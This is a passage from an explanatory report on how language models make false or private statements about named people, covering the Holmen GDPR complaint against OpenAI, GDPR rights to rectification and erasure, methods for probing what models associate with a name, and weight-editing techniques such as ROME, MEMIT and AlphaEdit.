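# Changing what a language model says about a person: model editing, activation steering and the duties of erasure and correction

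## What can a person demand when a language model says something about them?

People now use large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to look things up, including information about other people. Some of what the models produce about named people is false, out of date or private. European data protection law gives people rights over information about themselves, including rights to correction and deletion. However, a language model has no file on each person that its operator could open and amend. Researchers have developed several ways to change a model's answers about a person, but it is not obvious which of them, if any, would legally count as correction or deletion.

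In August 2024, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian from Trondheim with no public profile, typed "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" into ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. The date comes from Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children*. According to ChatGPT's answer, two of Holmen's sons, aged 7 and 10, had been found dead in a pond near the family home in December 2020, and Holmen had murdered them, had tried to murder a third son, and was serving 21 years in prison.

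None of it happened. Nobody has ever accused Holmen of a crime, as noyb (2025), a Vienna non-profit that brings data protection cases, wrote in the complaint it filed for him. But the answer was right about his home town and the number and sex of his children, and the gap between his sons' invented ages was close to the real one.

Holmen wrote to OpenAI and got a template reply. On 20 March 2025 noyb complained to Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and to "fine-tune" the model (train it a little further) so that its results about Holmen would be accurate. It also asked for a temporary restriction on the use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

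By then ChatGPT had begun searching the web when somebody asked who a person was, and noyb acknowledged in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the chatbot no longer repeated the murder story. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned a version since improved with online search. noyb replied that the model might still contain the false data, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well as data it shows.

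The case is still open. noyb had argued that Norway should deal with the complaint itself because OpenAI's Dublin office took no real decisions about the model, but Ireland now has the case as lead authority. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) defines the lead authority as the authority of the country where a company has its main establishment. noyb's case page listed the Irish authority in that role in June 2025 and still listed the case as pending in about November 2026, twenty months after the filing.

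### The model and the product around it

In a description that noyb quotes in the complaint, OpenAI says that a model learns how words tend to appear in context and then predicts the next most likely word, and each one after that. To make a prediction, software first splits the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer combines the numbers for each token with those for the tokens before it and passes new lists to the next layer. The numbers that the layers compute for a particular text are the model's activations. The weights are the numbers that determine how each layer computes. A large model has billions of weights, and they stay the same whatever the user types.

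The last layer gives a score to every token in the model's vocabulary. A token with score *s* gets the probability e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over all tokens. If only two words could follow "He is a", and "journalist" scored 3 and "criminal" 2, their probabilities would be 73% and 27%. The program then typically draws a token at random with those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next one. Two users can therefore ask the same model the same question and get a true answer and a false one, so a single answer without the false claim is weak evidence that the problem is fixed.

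Training sets the model's weights. A program runs the model on passages from an enormous body of text, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After this stage, called pretraining, developers usually fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples so that it answers questions and declines some requests. Nobody enters facts one by one. No weight is labelled with Holmen's name, and the weights that contribute to an answer about him also contribute to a great many other answers.

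ChatGPT is a product that contains such a model. The operator can place written instructions before the user's question. The product can search the web and add what it finds to the text the model processes. An output filter outside the model can block or rewrite an answer before the user sees it. Each of these can change what appears on the screen without changing the model's weights. In Holmen's case, it is hard to tell from outside which part changed the answer, because noyb describes the change as a new model that incorporates web search, so the weights may have changed too.

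A language model can get a fact about a person wrong either by repeating an error from a web page or by misstating a page that is correct. In *Personal Data Accuracy is a Blind Spot in LLM Privacy Research*, Magnussen and Böhme ask researchers to distinguish these failures. They consider the second more relevant to measure because the model itself introduces the error.

### Where a false statement comes from

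When a language model says something false about a person, it is sometimes, but not always, repeating what somebody wrote. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study of fabrications by language models, traced individual false claims back to the pretraining text. In some cases the text contained the correct fact and the model still produced a wrong one. In others the text contained the false claim, or a true one that became false outside its original setting. For some claims the text contained neither the right fact nor the wrong one, and the model had over-generalised. A single error can fit more than one of these cases, because the same body of text may contain news articles that place Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that place it in Kenya.

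A language model can make false statements about a person even when every sentence in its training data is true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) relates text generation to the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid, and argues that the same statistical factors cause errors in both. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from other facts about them, so a model has no pattern to rely on if it has seen the date too rarely. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, we should expect a model that has only been pretrained to invent answers for at least 20% of birthday facts. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid these errors, but pretraining favors likely text, which includes confidently stated dates.

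Private people are in roughly the same position as those rare birthdays, or a worse one. Questions of the form "Who is X?" are mostly about people in the news, and the usual answer gives a nationality and then the event that made the person known. The answer about Holmen follows this pattern, down to the remark that he "gained attention due to a tragic event". It is plausible that the model simply filled in the pattern, but nobody has confirmed this, and it doesn't explain the details that were correct. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* calls the origin of those details unclear. Silicon UK reports that Holmen typed the question among a string of other prompts. A model processes anything typed earlier in the same conversation, so his own prompts are one possible source.

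Jansen goes further in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, arguing that hallucinations, the field's word for such inventions, never reproduce incorrect training data. This is true if the word means new information, as Jansen defines it. The distinction does not help a complainant much, because a false answer looks the same on the screen whether or not it came from a false web page.

### Three demands that are easy to confuse

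Someone in Holmen's position might want the product to stop producing the statement. A filter on the name can do this, but it also blocks correct statements about the person. Microsoft, for example, blocked its chatbot from using the name of the German journalist Martin Bernklau at all after the chatbot had described him as a criminal. The person might instead want the product to give the correct answer, which matters to a journalist whose work depends on people being able to find him. Or the person might want the information removed from the model itself, so that no rewording of a question can bring it back and nobody who runs the model without the filter can find it.

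A company can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. In April 2024, noyb filed an earlier complaint asking OpenAI to correct or erase a public figure's date of birth, which ChatGPT had gotten wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct the date and could only block it on certain prompts. Blocking would stop ChatGPT from giving the date on those prompts, but the complaint had asked for correction or erasure. Similarly, web search stopped ChatGPT from telling ordinary users the murder story, but this does not show that anything was removed from the model's weights.

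Removal can also fail to stop a model from inventing claims about a person. If the model invented the murders because its training text contained almost nothing about Holmen, removing the little it did contain would leave the cause in place, and the next answer could be a different invention. A person who wants accurate answers needs correction, or at least a model that reliably answers "I don't know".

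The request in Holmen's complaint mixes these aims. Asking for the model to be fine-tuned towards accurate results is a demand for correction. Asking for "the defamatory output" to be deleted could mean preventing it in future, but it could also refer to the original conversation, which noyb noted still existed at a permanent link. OpenAI could delete that conversation like any other stored record, but changing the model is harder.

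### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR, in full *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The law calls this person the data subject. Its duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. Three of the GDPR's provisions matter most here.

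Under the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, personal data must be accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. The duty applies even if nobody complains, and the controller must be able to show that it complies. However, the law requires only reasonable steps, and whether data count as inaccurate depends on the purposes of the processing. OpenAI warns users that answers may be wrong, but noyb's lawyers say that a disclaimer cannot replace the duty, and they read the warning as an admission that OpenAI cannot meet it.

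Article 16 gives people a right to rectification. On request, the controller must correct inaccurate personal data about them without undue delay. They can also have incomplete data completed, for instance by adding a supplementary statement.

Article 17 gives a right to erasure, but only on certain grounds, which the GDPR lists:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the original purpose;
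- the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains;
- the person objects to the processing and the objection prevails;
- the processing was unlawful;
- another law requires erasure;
- the controller collected the data in offering an online service to a child.

The list does not name inaccuracy, so a person who wants a false statement erased would probably rely on unlawful processing and argue that inaccurate data breach Article 5. There are exceptions for freedom of expression and information, legal obligations and public tasks, public health, archiving and research, and legal claims. The exception for expression could defeat a politician's request to erase accurate reporting, but it is much harder to see how it would protect an invented claim that someone committed murder.

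Under Article 18, a person who contests the accuracy of their data can have its use restricted while the controller checks it. Article 19 requires the controller to tell each recipient of the data about a correction or erasure, unless telling them is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

Holmen's complaint alleges only a breach of Article 5(1)(d), so a ruling could settle what the accuracy principle requires of OpenAI in general but leave open what an individual can obtain under Articles 16 and 17. There is also a dispute over whether a model itself, as distinct from its answers, contains personal data. The law may also change. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that EU governments were entering negotiations on amendments to the GDPR and wanted to keep its definition of personal data.

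Libel law is the obvious alternative to erasure and correction. In *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era*, Binns and Edwards (2024) begin with an example involving Reuben Binns, an Oxford academic. A website quoted him on whether robots can act, using words he did not remember saying, and described him as a professor at Cambridge. They suspect that a language model wrote the quotation. An injunction against the website would not stop the model from producing the same words for someone else, and libel law focuses on damages after the fact. Binns and Edwards conclude that erasure and correction may protect people better, though researchers are still working out whether compliance is technically feasible.

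### Eight ways to be wrong about a person

How feasible it is to meet a person's demand depends partly on the kind of error. Magnussen and Böhme searched incident databases, noyb's complaints and the research literature. They began with five kinds of error and arrived at eight after discussions with experts.

| Kind | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | The output contains an invented fact | Holmen is a convicted murderer |
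| Role | The event is real, but the person's part in it changes | Brian Hood, who exposed a bribery scandal in Australia, becomes one of the people convicted in it |
| Relation | Two real parties have a different connection | Mark Walters, who received an award from a foundation, becomes its treasurer |
| Identity | People with the same or similar names merge | Two US senators called Grundy, a century apart, become one man |
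| Time | The information is outdated or misdated | Nicola Sturgeon is still Scotland's first minister in December 2024, after resigning in 2023 |
| Location | The place is wrong | Barack Obama was born in Kenya |
| Context | Something true moves to the wrong setting | Bob Marley says in an interview that he shot a sheriff, which is a line from his song |
| Inference | The model adds a conclusion without evidence | Alice is a woman, so she is a mother |

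There were few documented cases and some of the examples are made up, so the scheme does not show how common each kind is. One answer can fall under several headings. Robby Starbuck, for example, faced invented claims that he had joined the Capitol riot and denied the Holocaust, and a judgement that he was unfit to raise his children.

The scheme is most useful for showing where deletion is the wrong remedy. Hood is connected with the bribery scandal because he exposed it, so breaking the link between his name and the scandal would remove that true fact along with the false conviction. The merged biography of the two Grundys has no false date to delete, because every date is correct for one of them; the model has to keep the two people apart. Magnussen and Böhme accordingly judge invented facts, wrong places and outdated information relatively straightforward to handle, since removal largely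 fixes them, and the other kinds of error harder. Their ranking seems right where a false statement has a source in the training data. The false statement about Holmen may have no such source, in which case there is little to remove even though it is a plain invented fact.

An operator who wants to change such answers can use four kinds of methods. Model editing changes the model's answer about a chosen fact without full retraining, in its best-known form by altering a small part of the weights. Activation steering alters the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights unchanged. Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Output filtering blocks or rewrites the model's text before the user sees it, without changing the model.

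## How can one find out what a model associates with a named person?

Before an operator can edit or delete what a model says about a person, somebody has to list the statements to change. Machine unlearning researchers call the facts a model should lose the forget set and the facts it should keep the retain set, and they usually take both as given. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, points out that this skips the step of working out which facts about a particular person a model can produce.

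To find out what a language model associates with a person, a tester has to question the model or measure the probabilities it gives to different answers, because it has no entries to look up. A search engine keeps an index that links words to web pages, so people can send in the addresses of pages they object to, and the company can remove those pages from the results for their name. Google receives about 47,000 such requests a month, according to Staufer.

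The nearest thing to an index of a model's associations comes from asking it a very large number of questions. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes a program that asks a model for facts about one starting subject, then about every person, place or thing named in the answers, and so on. The resulting collection holds 38.4 million statements about 1.6 million subjects, with a description of each subject to keep namesakes apart. In a hand-checked sample of 200 statements, 94.5% were true and 2% false. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (2025) reports that an earlier run on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini cost $3,500 and took 27 hours, so a company could afford the method. However, the program only reaches subjects mentioned in answers about other subjects, so it would probably never have reached a private person such as Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

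### Testing one fact at a time

For a private person, starting from the name makes more sense. *ProPILE* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2023) introduced a tool that lets people test a model with their own data. A person enters, say, a name and an email address, and the tool asks the model to continue a sentence with the phone number. The tool covered phone numbers, email addresses, postal addresses, family relationships and universities. OPT-1.3B, a small model, on average gave the true details a higher probability than random ones from other people, except for universities, where the difference was not significant. But five hand-written prompts produced the exact phone number for fewer than one person in 20,000. A prompt that the researchers optimised on 128 other people's records raised this to 1.3%.

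Staufer's dataset, WikiMem, extends the idea to 243 properties. It treats a fact as a person, a property and a value, such as Simone de Beauvoir, place of birth, Paris. The properties come from Wikidata, a public database, and range from occupation and spouse to blood type and "convicted of". For each property, WikiMem has probe sentences in several wordings (5,650 sentences in all) and 100 alternative values taken from other people. To test one fact, a program puts the true value and each alternative in turn into the same sentence, and measures the probability the model gives each version.

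The measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which adds up over the tokens *w* of a sentence:

NLL = −Σ log p(*w*ₜ | all earlier tokens)

A token with a probability of 50% adds 0.69 and a token with a probability of 1% adds 4.6, so a lower NLL means a more probable sentence. On its own, the NLL mostly shows which values are common. "Teacher" will beat "biologist" for almost anybody. Staufer therefore corrects for what the model would guess about an unnamed person and about people with similar names:

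s(*h*, *v*) = [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h*, *v*)] − α × average of [NLL(*h*₀, *v*) − NLL(*h̃*, *v*)]

Here *h* is the person, *v* the value, and *h*₀ a generic subject such as "this person". The average runs over variants *h̃* of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for Jane Doe, and α is set to 1. The first bracket measures how much the name raises the probability of the value, and the second measures how much similar names raise it.

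Suppose Jane Doe is a biologist, and the model gives these invented numbers (leaving out the tokens of the name itself, which add the same amount for every value):

| Value | NLL, "this person" | NLL, "Jane Doe" | Average NLL, similar names | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| biologist | 7.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 3.0 − 0.5 = 2.5 |
| teacher | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 |
| nurse | 4.0 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 |

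"Teacher" is the most probable word after Jane Doe's name, but it is about as probable after any other name. Her name makes "nurse" more probable, but similar names do so nearly as much. "Biologist" has the highest score, with a lead of 2.3 over the best false value, so WikiMem counts the fact as memorised in this wording. WikiMem also reports a strength, which is the number of standard deviations by which this lead exceeds the average lead of all the candidates.

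With α = 1, the "this person" terms cancel, so the score is the average NLL for similar names minus the NLL for the real one, or 6.5 − 4.0 = 2.5 for "biologist". The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of similar names. If "Enaj" suggests a woman less strongly than "Jane" does, the test can count a guess from the first name as a memorised fact.

Staufer ran the test on 15 models with between 410 million and 70 billion weights. The 200 subjects all had Wikidata entries, half of them with a high web presence and half with a low one. Only five of the 243 properties were tested: occupation, languages, place of birth, sex or gender, and citizenship. Each had 11 wordings. Four of the models show the range:

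| Model | Rate, well-known people | Rate, lesser-known people | Lesser-known people with no fact memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 26.3% | 11.7% | 7 of 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.8% | 22.4% | 3 of 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 13.5% | 23 of 100 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 19.4% | 6.9% | 46 of 100 |

Every model did better on well-known people. Model size had a less consistent effect. For lesser-known people, the rate rose from 4.4% in the smallest Pythia model to 11.7% in the 6.9B version, but fell to 9.5% in the 12B version, and Llama's 70B model scored lower than its 8B model. The strength of the memorised facts, however, kept rising with size. Staufer suspects that the developers of Mistral Small filtered or deduplicated its training data. Even the lesser-known group does not represent the general public well, because private people seldom have Wikidata entries. RWKU, a benchmark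 for deletion methods, has the same limitation.

The rates also depend heavily on how one counts. The table uses a strict count, which favors facts that come first consistently across the wordings. If one successful wording is enough, Llama 3.1 8B's rate for well-known people rises from 38.8% to more than 80%. Staufer suggests that this lenient count may be closer to the legal question, which is whether someone could retrieve the data by reasonably foreseeable means. This seems right, but the lenient count also includes some values that come first by chance. With 100 alternatives and 11 independent wordings, a value with no connection to the person would come first at least once about 10% of the time.

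### Commercial models and ordinary people

WikiMem needs the probability of a whole sentence written by the tester. Commercial chat interfaces only report probabilities for text the model itself produces, and some report none. *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?* (Staufer and Morehouse, 2026) presents LMP2, a browser tool that works within these limits. It takes a person's name and the true answer, cuts the answer to its first two characters, and asks the model to complete the fragment, as in "Harry Potter's residence is Ho". It repeats this with 20 random beginnings, in up to five wordings, and compares the results with those it gets when "this person" replaces the name. The tool then ranks the completed words by how often they appear and how probable they are. If the company hides the probabilities, each completion counts as one vote. A confidence score measures how far the answers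 converge on a single value.

Staufer and Morehouse tried the method on eight models, using 100 famous people and 100 invented names. Confidence was higher for the famous people, although the gap was small for Gemini Flash 2.0 and Llama 3.1 8B. Grok-3 and GPT-5 were the most accurate. High confidence did not guarantee a correct answer. For example, many models kept giving "ambidextrous" for handedness or "+1" for a phone number.

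They then had 303 residents of 19 EU countries use the tool on GPT-4o with their own names. Each participant chose three of 50 features and judged the answers. Of the top guesses, 45% were correct. These are some of the features that at least 30 people chose:

| Feature | People who chose it | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Sex or gender | 105 | 94% |
| Sexual orientation | 61 | 84% |
| Native language | 56 | 77% |
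| Eye colour | 54 | 72% |
| Place of birth | 39 | 38% |
| Occupation | 30 | 7% |
| Date of birth | 44 | 4% |
| Height | 47 | 0% |

Staufer and Morehouse's main result is that GPT-4o gave 11 of the 50 features with at least 60% accuracy. The count is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the 11 is the number of people the participant has killed, which eight people chose and for which zero is a safe guess, and another is awards received, which only three people chose. Few participants tested the features that had most worried the 155 people in an earlier survey. Four chose their phone number and nine chose a medical condition, and GPT-4o got none of these right.

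Of the participants, 72% said they would want language models to erase or correct any personal data generated about them. They regarded only 4% of the answers they saw as privacy violations, and were unsure about another 9%. Many people apparently want control over such statements even when the statements don't bother them. The question combined erasure and correction, so we can't tell which of the two people want. The participants were also mostly young and male, and volunteered through a paid survey site.

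### A memorised fact or a guess from the name

A model can be right about a person without having learned anything about that person in training. Someone called Jane is probably a woman, and someone with a Portuguese surname may well speak Portuguese. But a random guess at a full date of birth has less than a 1 in 35,000 chance of being right. GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave famous people's dates of birth with a precision of at least 83%, so they must have learned many of these from training data. For ordinary participants, GPT-4o was correct about 4% of the time.

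Guessing from names probably explains much of the success with ordinary people. Accuracy was 50.3% among participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background, and 28.4% among those who thought it did not. Accuracy was 61% for information that participants had seen or put online, and 32% for the rest. Staufer and Morehouse take this as a sign that inference does not explain all of the success. But this comparison mixes features that are easy and hard to guess. Most participants said their sex was online, but a first name usually reveals it. Most also said their occupation was online, but GPT-4o nearly always failed to identify it.

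Eye colour looks like a better case for memorisation. GPT-4o was often right about people with blue eyes, so it wasn't simply answering "brown" every time. However, LMP2 gives the model the first two letters of the true answer, so some of the fragments for a blue-eyed participant ended in "bl". The random beginnings never pair two consonants, so none of them would have prompted "blue" this way. The comparison with "this person" should remove some of this help, but it's hard to say how much. In a check on famous people, the tool recovered about 53% of facts without random beginnings and at most 54% with them, so the fragments of true answers may account for most of the facts it recovered.

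In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the same problem for email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages. They measured how much of the answer each prompt gave away by the longest run of characters the two shared. The models recovered a few email addresses from names, but about 80% of these were Gmail addresses, and most followed common patterns such as firstname.lastname. Among prompts with little overlap, recovery fell to nearly zero. More overlap also raised an address's probability equally whether or not the address had been in the training data, so a high probability alone does not show memorisation. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights and is several years old, so the result may not hold for current models.

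There is also no reliable way to check directly whether one detail was in the training data. Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025) found in *EL-MIA* that existing tests for this have limited success with single values such as a phone number.

The difference affects the choice of remedy. If a model infers someone's native language from their surname, or invents a claim about them, there may be nothing to delete, but an operator could still change or block the answer. Staufer and Morehouse argue that what matters to the person is that the model keeps attaching the claim to their name.

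### What these tests can miss

WikiMem starts from true values, but Holmen complained about a false one that nobody could have listed in advance. A tester who already knows the false claim could enter it in place of the true value. LMP2 also displays wrong answers, but only short ones about its 50 features. To discover an invented story, a tester has to ask open questions many times. If a model tells the story in one answer out of 50, there is a 13% chance that it won't appear in 100 independent attempts.

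A model that gives no answer may still have learned the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that many failures were failures to recall facts the models had encoded. Letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they did not give when asked directly. The gains were largest in difficult cases such as little-known facts, so a few direct questions about an obscure person may miss facts the model has learned.

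Testing is also harder when several people share a name. A tester can add a detail, such as "from Stuttgart", but Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues warn in *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits* (2026) that this may steer the model towards a stereotype. LMP2's probes are only in English. If a product searches the web, its answers can change when the search results do. Staufer and colleagues recommend that testers record the exact prompts, the model version, the time and the number of queries, and report how much the answer varied between wordings. This record would also be useful to someone bringing a complaint.

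Published tests also lag behind the models people use. The newest model in the LMP2 study is GPT-5, from 2025. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) covers the later GPT-5.2, but it examines personal information the model produces from conversations, not what the model associates with a name. There seems to be no published name test of any model released in 2026. An operator who receives a request would have to run a name test on the current version, and repeat it after each update.

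## How does editing a model's weights change a fact about a person?

An operator who has found a false statement about a person can try to change the weights behind it. Ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answer is an imprecise way to do this. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues tried it on the model GPT-J, which learned every new fact but then got almost 90% of questions about similar subjects wrong. The best-known editing methods calculate a much smaller change to one or a few of the model's weight matrices. These methods came out of research on how language models recall facts, and Meng and colleagues presented theirs, ROME, as a tool for that research rather than a practical way to correct models.

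### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by one matrix, applies a simple function to each number in the result, and multiplies the new list by a second matrix.

Suppose a language model is given the text "Jane Doe works as a". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) describes three steps in how the model completes it. First, at the last token of the name, the feed-forward parts of the early layers build up many attributes that the model associates with Jane Doe, not only her job. Information about the relation, "works as a", then reaches the final token of the text. Finally, attention in later layers picks out the attribute that fits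 the relation, and the model predicts the next word from it.

Part of a model's answer about a person does not depend on the person's name. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) identified units in the model's attention layers that supply typical answers for a relation, whoever the sentence is about, although this seemed less true of larger models. After "works as a", for example, such units would favour common jobs. An edit tied to one person's name does not change these units, so they could still supply the kind of stock answers that may have contributed to the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

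Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for the decisive activations. The method runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers record all its activations. In the second run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" drops. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one recorded activation. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carries information about the answer.

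The experiment covered 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward parts of the middle layers contributed most of the effect at that token. There were exceptions. The model's answer for where Madame de Montesson died seemed to depend mainly on the word "Madame", which suggests that the answer was a guess inferred from her title.

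In GPT-J, tracing a fact to a layer does little to predict whether an edit there will succeed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing results with edit success for 652 facts that the model completed correctly. At layer 6, the usual layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Edits worked well in every layer tested except the last, even though tracing placed many of the facts in other layers.

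An edit can therefore succeed without changing the part of the model that produced the old answer, so a successful edit is no evidence that the old information is gone. This matters a lot to someone who wants the information removed, but hardly at all to someone who only wants a new answer.

### How ROME calculates an edit

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes the second feed-forward matrix in one layer. This matrix, W, turns one list of numbers, *k*, into another, *v*, so that *v* = W*k*. Meng and colleagues treat W as a store in which *k* is a key and *v* is its value. At the last token of a person's name, the key represents the person and the value represents what the model associates with them.

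Let the columns of K be the keys for text the model already handles, and the columns of V their values. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit between the two, so that it minimises the squared error ‖WK − V‖². Setting the derivative to zero gives:

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix Ŵ should still fit the old pairs as well as possible, but it must turn the person's key *k*\* into a new value *v*\*:

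minimise ‖ŴK − V‖², subject to Ŵ*k*\* = *v*\*

The standard method for such a constraint adds a list of unknown multipliers, Λ. Setting the derivative to zero again gives:

ŴKKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λ*k*\*ᵀ

Now subtract the first equation from this one and write C for KKᵀ:

(Ŵ − W)C = Λ*k*\*ᵀ, and so Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

Putting this into the constraint Ŵ*k*\* = *v*\* determines Λ:

Λ = (*v*\* − W*k*\*) / (*k*\*ᵀC⁻¹*k*\*)

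The numerator is the gap between the new value and the old one. C reflects which keys are common, and ROME estimates it from Wikipedia text. Every row of the change is a multiple of the same list, (C⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ, so the change has rank one.

A program gets *k*\* by running the model on the person's name after each of 50 short random beginnings and averaging the keys. It gets *v*\* by adjusting the layer's output step by step until the model gives the edit target a high probability. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Jane Doe is a" close to what they were, so that the edit changes her job without changing everything else about her. This penalty could work against someone in Holmen's position, because the false statement may be one of the continuations it preserves, as in "is a convicted murderer".

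ROME's calculation does not use the old answer, so an operator could in principle use ROME against an invented claim as well as a memorised one. But the operator has to supply a short prompt and a short answer. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, points out that weight editors cannot take in a paragraph of evidence and write the relevant parts into the weights. The operator would first have to break a false story like the one about Holmen into separate claims.

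### What the edit does to other people

A two-by-two matrix can show the side effects. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so W maps every key to itself before the edit. The person whose fact is being corrected has the key (1, 0), and the new value is (0, 2). The new value minus the old one is (0, 2) − (1, 0) = (−1, 2). The denominator is 1, so the formula adds the column (−1, 2) times the row (1, 0) to W, and the edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (2, 1).

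The key (1, 0) now returns (0, 2), as intended. A second person's key, (0, 1), still returns (0, 1) because it doesn't overlap with the edited key. A third person's key, (0.8, 0.6), returned (0.8, 0.6) with the original matrix but returns (0, 2.2) with the edited one. This key overlaps with the edited key by 0.8, so the third person receives 80% of the first person's correction.

The model computes the key at the last token of the name, from activations that already reflect the whole name and some of what the model associates with it. Two people may therefore have similar keys if they share a surname, a profession or a part in the same news story. If an operator corrects the model's claim that one local politician took bribes, the edit could also change what the model says about a colleague with a similar name. That change is unpredictable, because the operator chose the new value to suit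 the first person and nobody has checked it for the second.

Real edits do less damage than the one in the example, because real keys have thousands of numbers and the keys for most pairs of people overlap much less. C also helps by reducing the change in directions that many existing keys share. But C is computed from Wikipedia text, so it gives the least protection to keys unlike those in that text, and the keys for private people may well be among them.

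### Many facts at once, and protecting the rest

ROME makes one edit at a time. MEMIT, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced, makes thousands together and spreads the change over several layers. Its developers reported that it could handle about 100 times as many edits as other methods of the time. According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main mathematical difference is that MEMIT drops the strict condition Ŵ*k*\* = *v*\*. It adds the error on the new facts to the error on the old ones and minimises the sum. With the new keys and values in the columns of K₁ and V₁, the change to one layer, as *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) writes it, is:

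Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT therefore balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. In the two-number example, it would move the edited key only halfway, to (0.5, 1), and the similar key half as far as ROME would.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, argue that such a compromise sacrifices too much of the old knowledge when edits pile up. Their method confines the change to directions that the preserved keys do not use. A program takes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes their keys K₀, and finds the directions in which these keys have almost no extent. The matrix P projects any change onto those directions, which mathematicians call the null space of K₀. Then ΔPK₀ = 0, and therefore:

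(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The edit does not change the layer's output for any of the preserved keys. AlphaEdit also adds a term that protects earlier edits and another that keeps the change small.

Suppose the third person's key, (0.8, 0.6), is the only one in the preserved sample. Leaving out the term that keeps the change small, the three methods give these results:

| Key | Before | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
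|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the person to correct | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0.5, 1) | (0, 2) |
| (0.8, 0.6), a similar person | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 2.2) | (0.4, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (0, 1), an unrelated person | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1.33, −1.67) |

AlphaEdit protects the similar person perfectly. But the only direction left for the change also affects the unrelated person, who was not in the sample and whom the other two methods left alone. The example exaggerates the problem, because thousands of dimensions leave more room for the change, but it still shows that the guarantee covers only the sample. Even there, the guarantee is approximate. In practice no direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues treat directions with very small values as empty. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) notes that the resulting leakage accumulates from one edit to the next.

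### How researchers score an edit

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) formally define the aim of an edit in *Editing as Unlearning*. The edited model should return the edit target *y*\* for every input *x* that the edit should cover, and the original model's output for every other input. The target may be a corrected fact or, for a deletion, a refusal.

Researchers usually evaluate edits with three scores. Success, also called efficacy or reliability, is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the wording used in the edit. Generalisation is the share for which it gives the new answer to other wordings, such as "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" after an edit that used "To whom was Grete Stern married?". Locality, or specificity, is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same.

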